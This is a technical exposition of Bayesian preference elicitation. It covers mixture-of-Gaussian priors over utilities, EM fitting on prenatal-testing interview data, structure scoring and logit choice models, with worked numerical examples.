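With several parameters, the covariances determine how far one answer shifts the other estimates. Suppose the agent expects a woman's utility for a miscarriage followed by a successful pregnancy to be about 0.6, and her utility for a miscarriage with no later pregnancy to be about 0.4. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2, and their correlation is 0.8. She states 0.4 for the first outcome, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The agent's estimate for that outcome falls to 0.44. Its estimate for the second falls to 0.27, and the standard deviation of that estimate shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14. With zero correlation, the second estimate would have stayed at 0.4.

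Chajewska and Koller tested how much the prior helped, using simulated people whose true parameters they knew. Estimates that used the prior had smaller errors than plain least squares, and the errors fell faster as the amount of data grew. The test was favourable because the model had the same factorisation as the process that generated the data.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence that correlations between preferences matter. The system it describes learns how people like a language model to answer, using 15 criteria such as tone or level of detail. When a simulated user rejects a conversational tone, for instance, the system infers that the user probably wants formal definitions. After five questions, it reached 77 to 87 per cent of the score possible with full knowledge of the user, compared with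 72 to 82 per cent for assuming average preferences. When the researchers removed the correlations, performance stayed close to that baseline, however many questions the system asked.

A simpler model ignores the correlations but still pulls each user's estimated weights towards the average. For image generation, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) models each user's weights as a shared average plus a personal deviation, with an independent Gaussian prior on each deviation. This helps most when each user has compared only a few pairs of images.

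### What a mixture adds

Consider a patient with a serious illness. The agent scores each possible outcome from 0 to 1 for length of life and for comfort, and her utility is

u = w × length + (1 − w) × comfort

The parameter w is the weight she puts on living longer. An outcome that scores 0 on both has utility 0 whatever her weight, and one that scores 1 on both has utility 1, so all the candidate functions share two anchors. Suppose that 70 per cent of patients mostly want comfort and 30 per cent mostly want more time. The prior for w is the mixture

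0.7 N(0.3, 0.1²) + 0.3 N(0.8, 0.1²)

where N(m, s²) is a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. This prior has mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.25. A single Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation puts much of its probability where there are hardly any patients. It gives a 15 per cent chance that w lies between 0.5 and 0.6, while the mixture gives 2 per cent. It also puts 5 per cent of its probability outside the range from 0 to 1, against less than 1 per cent for the mixture.

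With several parameters, a mixture can also express correlations that differ between groups, whereas a single Gaussian has the same correlation between two parameters for everyone. For example, among patients who want comfort, those who dislike being in hospital might also dislike strong painkillers, while among other patients the two attitudes might be unrelated.

If the parameters w follow a mixture of Gaussians, so do the true utilities Aw, because a linear function of a Gaussian variable is Gaussian. For each type, the utilities have mean Aμ and covariance AΣAᵀ, and the probabilities of the types stay the same. For example, an outcome that scores 0.9 for length and 0.2 for comfort has utility 0.2 + 0.7w, so the patient's utility for it has the distribution 0.7 N(0.41, 0.07²) + 0.3 N(0.76, 0.07²). The types can have different numbers of parameters, because each type still assigns one utility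 to each outcome. But the utilities generally don't follow a mixture of Gaussians if a parameter enters nonlinearly, as when utility is money raised to an unknown power.

Chajewska and colleagues point out that a mixture of Gaussians can approximate any density as closely as one likes. But its components needn't correspond to real groups. If the weights in one population were merely skewed, two Gaussians would fit them better than one, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that there were two kinds of patient. Fitting more components also requires more data. In their test of a prenatal adviser, they used a single Gaussian without correlations because their database was too small to learn anything more complex reliably.

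Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) ran a test with more data in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. In their method, a user's reward function is a weighted sum of shared reward functions. A neural network summarises each user's past comparisons as a Gaussian, and training keeps these Gaussians close to a mixture prior. Replacing the mixture with a standard Gaussian lowered the accuracy of predicted preferences on all three benchmarks. The largest drop was from 95.3 to 91.7 per cent. On that benchmark, training without any prior gave 93.3 per cent, so the standard Gaussian was worse than no prior. The mixture was learned from data, whereas the standard Gaussian was fixed in advance, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the prior rather than from having several components.

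### Updating on a stated value

The agent asks the patient how much weight she puts on living longer, and she says 0.6. Suppose such answers contain noise with standard deviation 0.1. The agent first updates each type separately. The noise is as large as the spread within each type, so each new mean lies halfway between the old mean and her answer.

The agent then calculates how likely the answer was under each type. Stated values vary among people of one type because their true weights differ and their answers are noisy. The variance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so the standard deviation is 0.141. The answer is 0.3 away from the first type's mean and 0.2 away from the second's, which gives relative likelihoods of exp(−0.3²/0.04) = 0.105 and exp(−0.2²/0.04) = 0.368. Multiplying these by the prior weights gives 0.074 and 0.110, which become 0.40 and 0.60 when rescaled to add up to 1.

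| | Mostly comfort | Mostly longer life | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| Mean before | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Weight after | 0.40 | 0.60 | |
| Mean after | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation after | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The overall mean rises from 0.45 to 0.60. Half of the rise comes from changes in the two types' means and half from changes in their weights.

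With the single Gaussian of mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.25, the same answer of 0.6 would have given a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.09. This mean is close to the mixture's, but the standard deviation is much smaller, and it would be 0.09 whatever the patient had said. With the mixture, the standard deviation depends on the answer. An answer of 0.3 would have left a standard deviation of 0.07, because 0.3 fits the first type well and the second very badly. An answer of 0.6 is unusual for both types, so it leaves more uncertainty.

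Learning the patient's type is useful only as a way of learning w. If the agent knew that w was exactly 0.6, there would still be a 16 per cent chance that the patient belonged to the first type, but her type would make no difference to her utilities. How much the agent should rely on 0.60 when it recommends a treatment depends on the options, as a later section discusses.

### Yes-or-no answers

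A standard gamble question at a single probability asks only whether a utility is above or below a threshold. If people never make mistakes, the answer removes all of the density on one side of the threshold. Chajewska and colleagues call what remains of a Gaussian a "strip". Boutilier allows for mistakes, so both sides remain but with different weights.

Suppose the agent asks the patient whether w is above 0.5, and people answer such questions wrongly 10 per cent of the time. She says yes. The agent multiplies the density above 0.5 by 0.9 and the density below it by 0.1, then rescales. (Boutilier's printed formula for this step has the two factors the wrong way round.) Each of the two Gaussians is now in two pieces:

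| Piece | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly comfort, w below 0.5 | 68.4% | 19.4% |
| Mostly comfort, w above 0.5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Mostly longer life, w below 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Mostly longer life, w above 0.5 | 29.96% | 76.5% |

The second type now has a probability of 77 per cent. If the agent had treated the answer as certainly correct, the probability would have been 95 per cent.

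Each piece is a truncated Gaussian that another question can split again. If the questions are about different utilities, the number of pieces can double each time, so ten questions can turn one Gaussian into 1,024 pieces. Boutilier suggests removing pieces with very low weight, or drawing samples from the whole density and fitting a smaller mixture to them. Removing pieces is faster, but it may discard a part of the density that later answers would have made important.

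Another way is to replace the pieces of each type with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. For the patients who mostly want comfort, this gives a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.13, up from 0.10 before the question. The surprising answer has made the agent less certain about patients of this type. The other type hardly changes. The overall mean is now 0.69.

Refitting the whole distribution would be slow with many correlated utilities, so Chajewska and colleagues use a shortcut. A joint Gaussian is equivalent to a Gaussian for one utility and a linear rule that predicts the others from it. A question about one utility changes only that utility's Gaussian, so the agent refits it and applies the same linear rule to obtain the rest. For a mixture, the agent also uses Bayes' rule to update the weights of the types. Because the result is an approximation, Chajewska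 and colleagues use it only to choose questions, and use the exact density to decide when to stop.

If the chance of a yes rises gradually with utility instead of jumping at a threshold, the density has no sharp cut. *Probit* models make this chance follow the cumulative normal curve. *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normal distributions* (2018) shows that a Gaussian prior then gives an exact posterior, which is a skewed generalization of the Gaussian. This avoids refitting, but the formula contains a normal probability with one dimension for every answer, which becomes slow to compute after many questions.

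### Other families of densities

The best family of distributions depends mainly on the kind of evidence. The table shows which families still contain the distribution after it is updated on each kind of answer, without an approximation, and how one answer can give information about other utilities.

| Family | After a stated value with Gaussian noise | After a yes-or-no answer at a threshold | Links between utilities |
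|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Gaussians | Exact | Needs refitting | Covariances and types |
| Mixture of truncated Gaussians | Exact | Exact, but with more pieces | Covariances and types |
| Mixture of uniforms | Needs refitting | Exact, but may have more pieces | Types only |
| Beta densities | Needs refitting | Needs refitting | None if independent |
| Gaussian process | Exact | Needs refitting | Similarity between options |
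| Weighted samples | Change the weights | Change the weights | Any |

Truncated Gaussians are the natural choice for a short series of yes-or-no questions. They also keep utilities between 0 and 1, unlike ordinary Gaussians. Their means are easy to calculate for one utility, but usually require numerical integration when several correlated utilities are bounded.

A mixture of uniforms makes the arithmetic even simpler. Suppose a utility is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and the person says it is above 0.5, in an answer that is 90 per cent reliable. The result is a uniform density from 0.2 to 0.5 with weight 0.1 and another from 0.5 to 0.8 with weight 0.9. If answers are always correct, only the second density remains. Braziunas and Boutilier used this family for the car rental problem because it let them calculate the best threshold for each question with a formula. Uniform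 densities are less suitable when utilities are strongly correlated, because it takes many boxes to follow a diagonal pattern. A range that starts with zero probability also stays at zero, whatever the person says.

A Beta density has two parameters and describes a single number between 0 and 1, so it suits one utility or weight when there are no correlations to track. It cannot have two humps in the middle of the range. The Beta density with the same mean and standard deviation as the patient's prior has one broad hump that peaks near 0.35. The Dirichlet extends the Beta to several weights that add up to 1. It keeps every weight between 0 and 1, but it makes every pair of weights negatively correlated, so it can't represent that people who value detail also tend to value worked examples.

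Gaussian processes suit attributes that vary continuously, such as money or travel time. As *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains, the utilities of any finite list of options are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a function of the options called a kernel. For example, a common kernel with a length scale of 50 dollars gives the utilities of 100 and 110 dollars a correlation of 0.98, and those of 100 and 200 dollars a correlation of 0.14. The covariances come from the similarity of the options instead of from data about other people.

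The method helps when the analyst knows only a few points on a curve and doesn't want to assume its shape. *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions* (2018) uses it to estimate a person's utility for money from a handful of answers, then derives their attitude to risk from the curve's slope and curvature. The method is less suited to outcomes such as a miscarriage or a type of test, where it is unclear what a small difference would be. It also doesn't by itself represent groups of people with different tastes.

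Another limitation is that error-free comparisons between pairs of options give only an ordinal utility function. The sizes of the gaps between utilities come from the prior, and an agent that averages the learned curves relies on those sizes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives an example in which a Gaussian process learns a utility curve from such comparisons. After 30 comparisons, the estimated curve implied the same preferences as the true one but had different values.

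The comparisons also make the exact posterior skewed, so Benavoli and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian process and list three ways to do so. Laplace's method matches the posterior's peak and the curvature there, expectation propagation adjusts the approximation one answer at a time, and a third method finds the Gaussian with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two densities differ) from the posterior. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) instead keeps the exact skewed posterior by extending the skew-normal result for probit answers to whole functions.

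Samples place the fewest restrictions on the model, since they work with any prior and any response model. The agent draws, say, a thousand utility functions from the prior and multiplies the weight of each by the probability it gives to the observed answer. But the number of useful samples falls quickly. After the patient's answer of 0.6, a thousand samples from her prior would be equivalent to only about 260 equally weighted ones, and every further question would reduce that number again. The agent can draw new samples from the posterior instead. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does this to learn how much a person cares about each of several qualities in a language model's answers. It uses a Dirichlet prior for the weights of these qualities and also treats the reliability of the person's choices as unknown. With this combination, the posterior has no convenient formula.

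Sampling can be slow if each sample is a complicated function and the agent has to find the best option for each one. For this reason, *Multi-Attribute Bayesian Optimization With Interactive Preference Learning* (2019) uses utility functions with few parameters, although its method would in principle also work with Gaussian processes.

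## Fitting the distribution to a database of people's stated utilities

The examples so far assumed that the agent knew the mixture's weights, means and covariances. In practice, an analyst must estimate them from a database of interviews, where each record lists the utilities one person stated for some of the outcomes. No record shows the person's type or true parameters. If the analyst knew those, estimating the mixture would only require computing the share of people in each type and the mean and covariance of their parameters. Bayes' rule would give each person's probable type and parameters if the mixture were known instead.

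Expectation-maximization (EM) solves this circular problem by alternating between the two calculations. It starts with a guess at the mixture, works out what each person is probably like, re-estimates the mixture from the results, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. Chajewska and Koller adapted it to utilities.

A simpler plan would be to fit an ordinary mixture to the stated utilities, but that would count noise as variation in taste.

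### The two steps of EM

The expectation step computes three quantities for each person and each type t:

- r, the probability that the person belongs to type t. It is proportional to P(t) times the density of her answers under that type, which is a Gaussian with mean Aₜμₜ and covariance AₜΣₜAₜᵀ + σₜ²I, where I is the identity matrix.
- b, the best estimate of her parameters if she belongs to type t, from the regularised least-squares formula.
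- B, the covariance matrix that describes the remaining uncertainty about those parameters.

The maximization step then re-estimates the mixture, with each sum running over all N people:

P(t) = sum(r) / N

μₜ = sum(r b) / sum(r)

Σₜ = sum(r [(b − μₜ)(b − μₜ)ᵀ + B]) / sum(r)

These sums are called expected sufficient statistics. They replace the counts, totals and squared deviations that the analyst would use if types and parameters were observed. The new noise variance is the average squared gap between stated and fitted utilities, plus a term for the uncertainty in the fitted utilities.

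Suppose five patients state how much weight they put on living longer rather than on comfort: 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The noise in their answers has a standard deviation of 0.1. The analyst starts with two equally common types of patient, with means of 0.4 and 0.6 and standard deviations of 0.1.

| Stated weight | Probability of the 0.6 type | Estimate if of the 0.4 type | Estimate if of the 0.6 type |
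|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The probabilities in the second column add up to 2.30, so the higher type's share becomes 2.30/5 = 0.46. The means move apart to 0.36 and 0.66, and the standard deviations become 0.09 and 0.12. For the lower type, the five estimates have a weighted variance of only 0.0039, because each has already moved halfway towards the type's mean. The term B, which accounts for the uncertainty about each patient, adds another 0.0050.

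After many rounds, the means approach 0.3 and 0.8 and the standard deviations shrink almost to zero, because noise alone can explain the remaining differences within each type. The analyst had to assume a noise level because one answer per patient isn't enough to separate taste from noise. With several answers per person, the analyst can estimate the noise level from how far the best-fitting factored utility function is from those answers.

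Bovy, Hogg and Roweis (2011), in *Extreme deconvolution*, derive nearly the same updates to fit a mixture to the velocities of stars near the Sun. Each star's record is noisy, and it is incomplete because the satellite Hipparcos measured motion across the sky but not towards or away from the Earth. Bovy, Hogg and Roweis prove that a round of EM never lowers the likelihood, which is the probability density of the data given the fitted mixture.

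EM can still stop at a local maximum. If both types in the example start identical, every patient is equally likely to belong to either, and EM never separates them. The usual remedy is to run EM from many random starting points. Bovy and colleagues also describe merging two of the fitted Gaussians, splitting a third, and running EM again.

### Missing answers

The analyst can compute r, b and B from whatever answers a person gave, so people who valued only some outcomes need no separate treatment. When a person gave fewer answers, b stays closer to the type's mean and B is larger, so her record has less influence on the estimates.

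This assumes that, given the recorded answers, whether an answer is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. The assumption fails if a woman breaks off an interview because one outcome upsets her. Leaving out her whole record doesn't solve the problem, since the fitted population then contains fewer women like her. Chajewska and Koller dropped the 19 women who had not finished, although their algorithm accepts incomplete records.

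### Why 51 interviews are not enough by themselves

The remaining 51 women each valued 22 outcomes, for a total of 1,122 values. An unrestricted Gaussian over 22 outcomes has 275 parameters, made up of 22 means and 253 distinct variances and covariances. A mixture of three such Gaussians also has two free weights, so it has 3 × 275 + 2 = 827 parameters, with fewer than 1.4 values to estimate each one.

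Three types of equal size would have 17 women each. Seventeen points in a 22-dimensional space vary in at most 16 directions, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, which the formula for a Gaussian density needs. *Regularized EM algorithm* (2023) notes that EM can crash when the sample isn't much larger than the number of dimensions.

A larger sample does not remove every problem of this kind. In an ordinary mixture without a fixed noise level, one type can centre on the patient who said 0.9 and become ever narrower. Each tenfold fall in its standard deviation raises the density at her answer tenfold, while the other type still covers everyone else, so the likelihood has no maximum. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) reports that once EM comes near such a solution, it moves towards it and diverges extremely fast.

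Chajewska and Koller's remedy is to put priors on the mixture's own parameters. A Dirichlet prior on the types' shares works like adding a few imaginary people to each type. A Normal-Wishart prior covers each type's mean and covariance. It has a guessed mean λ₀, worth ν₀ people, and a matrix R₀ and number β₀ that describe the expected spread and how firmly the analyst expects it. For a type with expected count ℓ, average estimate ȳ and total squared deviation S, where S includes the B terms, the updates are

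λ = (ν₀λ₀ + ℓȳ) / (ν₀ + ℓ)

R = R₀ + S + [ν₀ℓ / (ν₀ + ℓ)] (λ₀ − ȳ)(λ₀ − ȳ)ᵀ

with ν = ν₀ + ℓ and β = β₀ + ℓ. The type's new mean is λ, and its covariance is (ν + 1)R / [ν(β − m − 1)], where m is the number of utility parameters. (Chajewska and Koller's appendix multiplies by ν in defining the prior's covariance for the mean, where it should divide. Grzegorczyk (2025), in *A BGe score for tied-covariance mixtures of Gaussian Bayesian networks*, gives the standard form.)

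In the five-patient example, setting λ₀ = 0.5, ν₀ = 1, R₀ = 0.02 and β₀ = 4 amounts to expecting a standard deviation of about 0.14. With these values, the lower type's mean after the first round is 0.40 instead of 0.36, and its standard deviation is 0.13 instead of 0.09. Because R always contains R₀, the standard deviation can't fall below 0.06 however long EM runs. *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* proves in general that a prior of this kind on the covariances keeps the penalised likelihood bounded.

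Priors make the calculation stable, but they do not add information about these women. Factorisation reduces the number of parameters the analyst has to learn. An additive function of the five prenatal attributes has 9 parameters, so three additive types need 167 parameters, including a noise variance for each type, and they cover all 108 outcomes instead of 22. The analyst can also let all the types share one covariance matrix, as in Grzegorczyk's model. That cuts the 827 parameters to 321, but the model can then no longer represent two attitudes that are correlated in one group and not in another.

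### Choosing the factorisation

The analyst rarely knows which attributes interact, and the interactions may differ between types. With five attributes, there are 6,894 factorisations that use every attribute, and so about 55 billion different three-type models. Chajewska and Koller search these models greedily. At each step, they consider every change to one type's factorisation that adds an attribute to a subutility, removes one, or introduces a new subutility with a single attribute. They run EM on each candidate, move to the one with the best score, and stop when no change improves the score. Random restarts reduce the risk of stopping at a poor model.

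The score can't simply be the quality of the best fit, because a factorisation with more parameters can always match the data at least as well. Chajewska and Koller use the marginal likelihood, which averages the fit over all parameter values, weighted by the prior:

P(D | s) = ∫ P(D | ψ, s) P(ψ | s) dψ

Here D is the data, s the structure and ψ its parameters. Suppose the data give an estimate of 0.1, with a standard error of 0.1, for the coefficient that links activity and weather in the holiday example. A structure without the link fixes the coefficient at 0 and gives this estimate a density of 2.4. A structure with the link gives it a density of 4.0 if the coefficient is 0.1, but the average density is only 1.2 over a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, so the simpler structure is favored. If the estimate had been 0.3, the average densities would have been 0.04 without the link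 and 0.80 with it, strongly favoring the structure with the link.

The marginal likelihood also measures how well a model predicts, because its logarithm equals the model's total score for predicting each record from the records before it (Chickering and Heckerman, 2013, *Efficient Approximations for the Marginal Likelihood of Incomplete Data Given a Bayesian Network*, first circulated in 1996).

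With hidden types, the exact calculation would have to add up every way of assigning 51 women to three types, about 2 × 10²⁴ of them. Chajewska and Koller use an approximation that Peter Cheeseman and John Stutz devised for a clustering program called AutoClass:

log P(D | s) ≈ log P(D′ | s) + log P(D | ψ̃, s) − log P(D′ | ψ̃, s)

D′ is the database after EM has filled in the hidden values, and ψ̃ is EM's estimate of the parameters. For a completed database the marginal likelihood has a formula, which gives the first term. The other two correct for the pretence that the filled-in values were real observations. (Chajewska and Koller take the formula from Geiger and Heckerman, whose general version for Gaussian networks needed a correction, published in *Addendum on the scoring of Gaussian directed acyclic graphical models* (2014).)

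Chickering and Heckerman tested the Cheeseman–Stutz approximation on simulated data with binary variables and hidden classes. Their benchmark was the Laplace approximation, which is slower and which they assumed to be more accurate. With 400 records, 32 variables and four classes, the Cheeseman–Stutz score always chose the same number of classes as the benchmark, while the Bayesian information criterion, a common but cruder score, sometimes chose too few. On the largest problem, the Cheeseman–Stutz score took two or three seconds and the benchmark took 45 minutes or more. When the data had 32 classes, the Cheeseman–Stutz score chose about 16 more than the benchmark. Chickering and Heckerman counted this as a bias towards complex models, although the Cheeseman–Stutz choice was closer to the true number.

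A later test was less favourable to the Cheeseman–Stutz score. Beal and Ghahramani (2006), in *Variational Bayesian Learning of Directed Graphical Models with Hidden Variables*, scored all 136 structures in a small family, one of which had generated the data. With 40 records, the Cheeseman–Stutz score ranked the true structure 107th, while a much slower sampling method ranked it 17th. The Cheeseman–Stutz score did not rank it first until there were 5,120 records. Beal and Ghahramani also prove that another approximation, variational Bayes, can always come at least as close to the marginal likelihood. It took less than three times as long in their test, so it is probably the better choice for a new analysis. Neither test used Gaussian utilities, and the poor rankings at 40 records are partly due to the small amount of data.

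Running EM on every candidate is also slow. *Learning Mixtures of DAG Models* (Thiesson, Meek and colleagues, 2013) avoids this for mixtures of probability networks. Its method runs a few rounds of EM, treats the filled-in data as real while searching over structures, and then returns to EM with the resulting structure. This doesn't guarantee the best model, but the same shortcut could make larger utility problems manageable.

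### Results on the prenatal data

Chajewska and Koller fitted models with one, two and three types, separately for the standard gamble and the visual analogue scale. For both, the best model had three types with different factorisations. Models with several types scored substantially higher than models with one, and models whose types could have different factorisations scored higher than models whose types had to share one. The table below lists the groups of interacting attributes they found and the number of utility parameters that each factorisation implies over the full list of 108 outcomes.

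| | Visual analogue scale | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest type | No interactions (9) | Loss and future pregnancy (11) |
| Middle type | Fetus's status and loss (11) | Status and loss; loss and future pregnancy (13) |
| Most complex type | Knowledge, status and loss; loss, future pregnancy and test (33) | Knowledge and test; test and status; status and loss; loss and future pregnancy (19) |

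Chajewska and Koller call some of these interactions highly intuitive, since how bad it is to lose a pregnancy may well depend on whether the fetus was affected and on whether another pregnancy follows. But they warn that the database is too small to treat the models as the true structure of the population's utility functions.

The parameter counts support that warning. The standard gamble model has 395 parameters and the visual analogue model has 730, counting means, covariances, weights and noise variances. The most complex type on the visual analogue scale has 33 utility parameters, but each woman answered only 22 questions, so the prior has to determine the rest. Three was the largest number of types they tried, so a fourth might have scored higher. They did not test how well either model predicted the answers of women outside the database.

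The study behind the data gives another reason to expect individual differences. In *Can Preference Scores for Discrete States Be Used to Derive Preference Scores*, Kuppermann, Shiboski and colleagues (1997) interviewed 121 pregnant women (Chajewska and Koller describe 70 subjects) and tried to predict the value of a whole sequence of events from the values of its parts. On the visual analogue scale, regression explained 82 to 85 per cent of the variation in average scores, but any one woman's scores were hard to predict from the parts. They concluded that doctors advising an individual should ask her about complete sequences.

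### Results on simulated people

Simulations can show how much data the search needs, because the analyst knows the right answer. Chajewska and Koller used three attributes with 12 outcomes in all. They generated 10 to 20 distributions for each of three structures of the true utility function: additive, a chain u₁(X₁, X₂) + u₂(X₂, X₃), and no factorisation.

| True model | Simulated people | Result |
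|---|---|---|
| One type, additive | At most 2 | Correct structure |
| One type, chain | 100 to 750 | Correct structure |
| One type, no factorisation | 200 to 500 | Correct structure |
| Two types | 10 to 100 | One additive type and one without factorisation, whatever the truth |
| Two types | 1,000 to 5,000 | Correct, or wrong about one attribute in one subutility |

The quick success with additive functions means little because, as Chajewska and Koller recognise, Bayesian scores favour simple structures until the data rule them out. The fourth row is the most relevant to the prenatal results because the sample of 51 women falls within its range. The prenatal problem was also harder, with more attributes and up to three types. The visual analogue model has one additive type and one very complex type, which resembles the pattern that small samples produced whatever the true model was. This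 evidence therefore can't establish that the three types are real, although they may be.

Estimating the parameters is easier when the structure is known. In a second simulation, with four attributes and 24 outcomes, the fitted parameters generally approached the true ones as the sample grew. The comparison between the prior and plain least squares came from the same tests. Chajewska and Koller first learned the mixture from a sample, then estimated the parameters of separate simulated people. The learned prior reduced the errors with one type of person and with two, so the gain does not depend on knowing the population distribution in advance.

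### Smoothing and checking a new person's answers

The fitted mixture becomes the prior for the next person. For each type, the agent computes ŵ from her answers and replaces her stated utilities with Aₜŵ. It then averages the results, using the probability that she belongs to each type. To see whether her answers are unusual for a given type, it measures their distance from the type's mean, taking account of correlations and noise:

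d² = (u − Aₜμₜ)ᵀ (AₜΣₜAₜᵀ + σₜ²I)⁻¹ (u − Aₜμₜ)

In the earlier example, a miscarriage followed by a successful pregnancy has a mean utility of 0.6, and a miscarriage with no later pregnancy has a mean of 0.4. Both standard deviations are 0.2, the correlation is 0.8, and the noise is 0.1. Two women, Ann and Beth, each assign a utility to both outcomes.

| | Stated | Smoothed | d² | Women at least this unusual |
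|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 and 0.0 | 0.25 and 0.05 | 3.9 | 14% |
| Beth | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.55 and 0.62 | 10.2 | 0.6% |

Ann's first answer is further from the average than Beth's, and her second is just as far. But both of Ann's answers are low, which fits the correlation, and smoothing hardly changes them. Beth rates the miscarriage with no later pregnancy well above the one followed by a successful pregnancy. Smoothing removes most of that difference, which would be wrong if she doesn't want another child, so the agent should ask her again before smoothing her answers.

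With several types, a set of answers is unusual only if it fits none of them. The agent can simulate thousands of people from the mixture and count how many have answers with a lower density than Beth's. This percentage is rough when the database is small. We would expect no one as unusual as Beth among 51 women, so the figure of 0.6 per cent depends on the assumption that the Gaussian shape holds far from the data.

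A person can also have ordinary utilities but a factorisation that matches none of the types. Chajewska and Koller suggest asking her a few more questions than are needed to determine her parameters, and comparing her answers with the model's predictions. For an additive type with 9 parameters, a tenth answer far from the prediction would suggest either a mistake or an interaction the model leaves out.

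## Learning the distribution from choices and behaviour

Nearly everyone leaves a record of choices, though few people are ever interviewed about their utilities. Hospitals record which treatments their patients accepted, and companies that train language models have many comparisons in which someone preferred one answer to another. These records don't state the person's utilities, so to learn from them the agent needs a response model, which gives the probability of each choice given each utility function the person might have.

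### The logit rule

The most common response model is the logit rule. For a choice between options a and b,

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(a) − u(b)]))

If two options are equally good, the person chooses each with a 50 per cent chance, and the chance of choosing a rises towards 1 as its advantage grows. The positive number β controls how fast this chance rises. When β is near zero, the person chooses almost at random, and when it is very large, she almost always takes the better option. With more than two options, the chance of choosing each one is proportional to exp(β × its utility).

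The same rule follows if the person adds an independent random error to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total, provided the errors have a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail). Their standard deviation is then 1.28/β. If utilities range from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about 0.26 when β = 5. When β = 1, it is 1.28, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst outcomes.

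Bayes' rule turns a series of choices into a posterior:

p(u | choices) ∝ p(u) × P(choice 1 | u) × P(choice 2 | u) × …

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the errors in different choices are independent. A patient who remembers her last answer and repeats it gives the agent less information than the formula implies.

The seriously ill patient from the earlier example can choose between an aggressive treatment, which scores 1 for length of life and 0 for comfort, and a gentle one with the opposite scores. If w is the weight she puts on living longer, the aggressive treatment has utility w and the gentle one has utility 1 − w, so the difference is 2w − 1. This difference is −0.4 at the first type's mean weight of 0.3, and +0.6 at the second type's mean of 0.8. The second type, which mostly wants a longer life, has a prior probability of 0.30.

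| β | Chance that the comfort type chooses aggressive | Chance that the longer-life type does | Probability of the longer-life type after an aggressive choice | After a gentle choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 65% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 12% | 95% | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.03% | almost 100% | 0.999 | 0.00 |

For β = 5, the products are 0.7 × 0.119 = 0.083 and 0.3 × 0.953 = 0.286, so the posterior probability is 0.286 / (0.083 + 0.286) = 0.77. With β = 1, the agent would have to observe five aggressive choices in a row to reach 0.77.

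These figures are for patients exactly at the mean of their type. Averaging over the spread within each type lowers the 0.77 to 0.72, because some patients who lean towards comfort have weights close to 0.5 and choose the aggressive treatment fairly often.

The agent may also be unsure about β. If β is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the agent averages each type's chance of making the observed choice over the two values, then applies Bayes' rule. The probability of the longer-life type comes out at 0.57. The same choice lowers the probability that β is 5 from 0.50 to 0.44, since most patients who choose consistently would have taken the gentle treatment.

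The form of the utility function also affects what we can infer from a choice. In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum studied how people infer what others want. In a case they gave participants, John chose a holiday with three days on the beach and four on a cruise over one with four on the beach and two on a cruise. Next year he can have five days of each, or eight on the beach and two on a cruise.

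If the two kinds of day are substitutes, John's utility is α × beach + (1 − α) × cruise, and his first choice implies α is below 2/3. He will prefer five days of each only if α is below 1/2. With Bergen and colleagues' prior for α, which peaks at 1/2, the probability of this is 68 per cent if he makes no mistakes. If the two kinds of day are complements, his utility is the smaller of α × beach and (1 − α) × cruise. The same first choice implies α is above 0.4, and he is certain to prefer five days of each.

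In seven of the eight scenarios with clear substitutes or complements, the matching utility function fitted participants' predictions best. However, simple rules, such as choosing the bundle whose proportions are closest to those of the first choice, often fitted about as well, which weakens this evidence.

### Scale and noise

Under the logit rule, the probability of a choice depends only on the product of β and the utility difference. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of choices can separate β from the scale of the utilities. If a patient chooses the aggressive treatment 95 per cent of the time, the product is about 3, but the utility difference could be 0.6 with β = 5 or 0.3 with β = 10.

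This is harmless when the agent predicts more choices of the same kind by the same person, but it matters when the agent averages over utility functions. Suppose three past patients each judged twenty hypothetical cases like the one above. One chose the aggressive treatment 19 times, and the other two each chose the gentle treatment 15 times. A new patient is equally likely to resemble any of the three.

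The log odds equal β times the utility difference: 2.94 for the first patient and −1.10 for each of the others. If all three have the same β, the average utility difference is positive and the agent recommends the aggressive treatment. But their answers would fit equally well if the first patient cared no more about her treatment than the others and just answered more carefully. If her β is more than 34 per cent higher than theirs, the gentle treatment has the higher average utility.

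Analysts often set β to 1 for everyone, which amounts to assuming that a person who chooses more consistently has more at stake.

In the patient model, the weights on length and comfort add up to 1, so the agent can estimate both w and β from choices between varied pairs of treatments. The model's two anchors set the scale if we assume, as before, that the gap between them matters equally to everyone.

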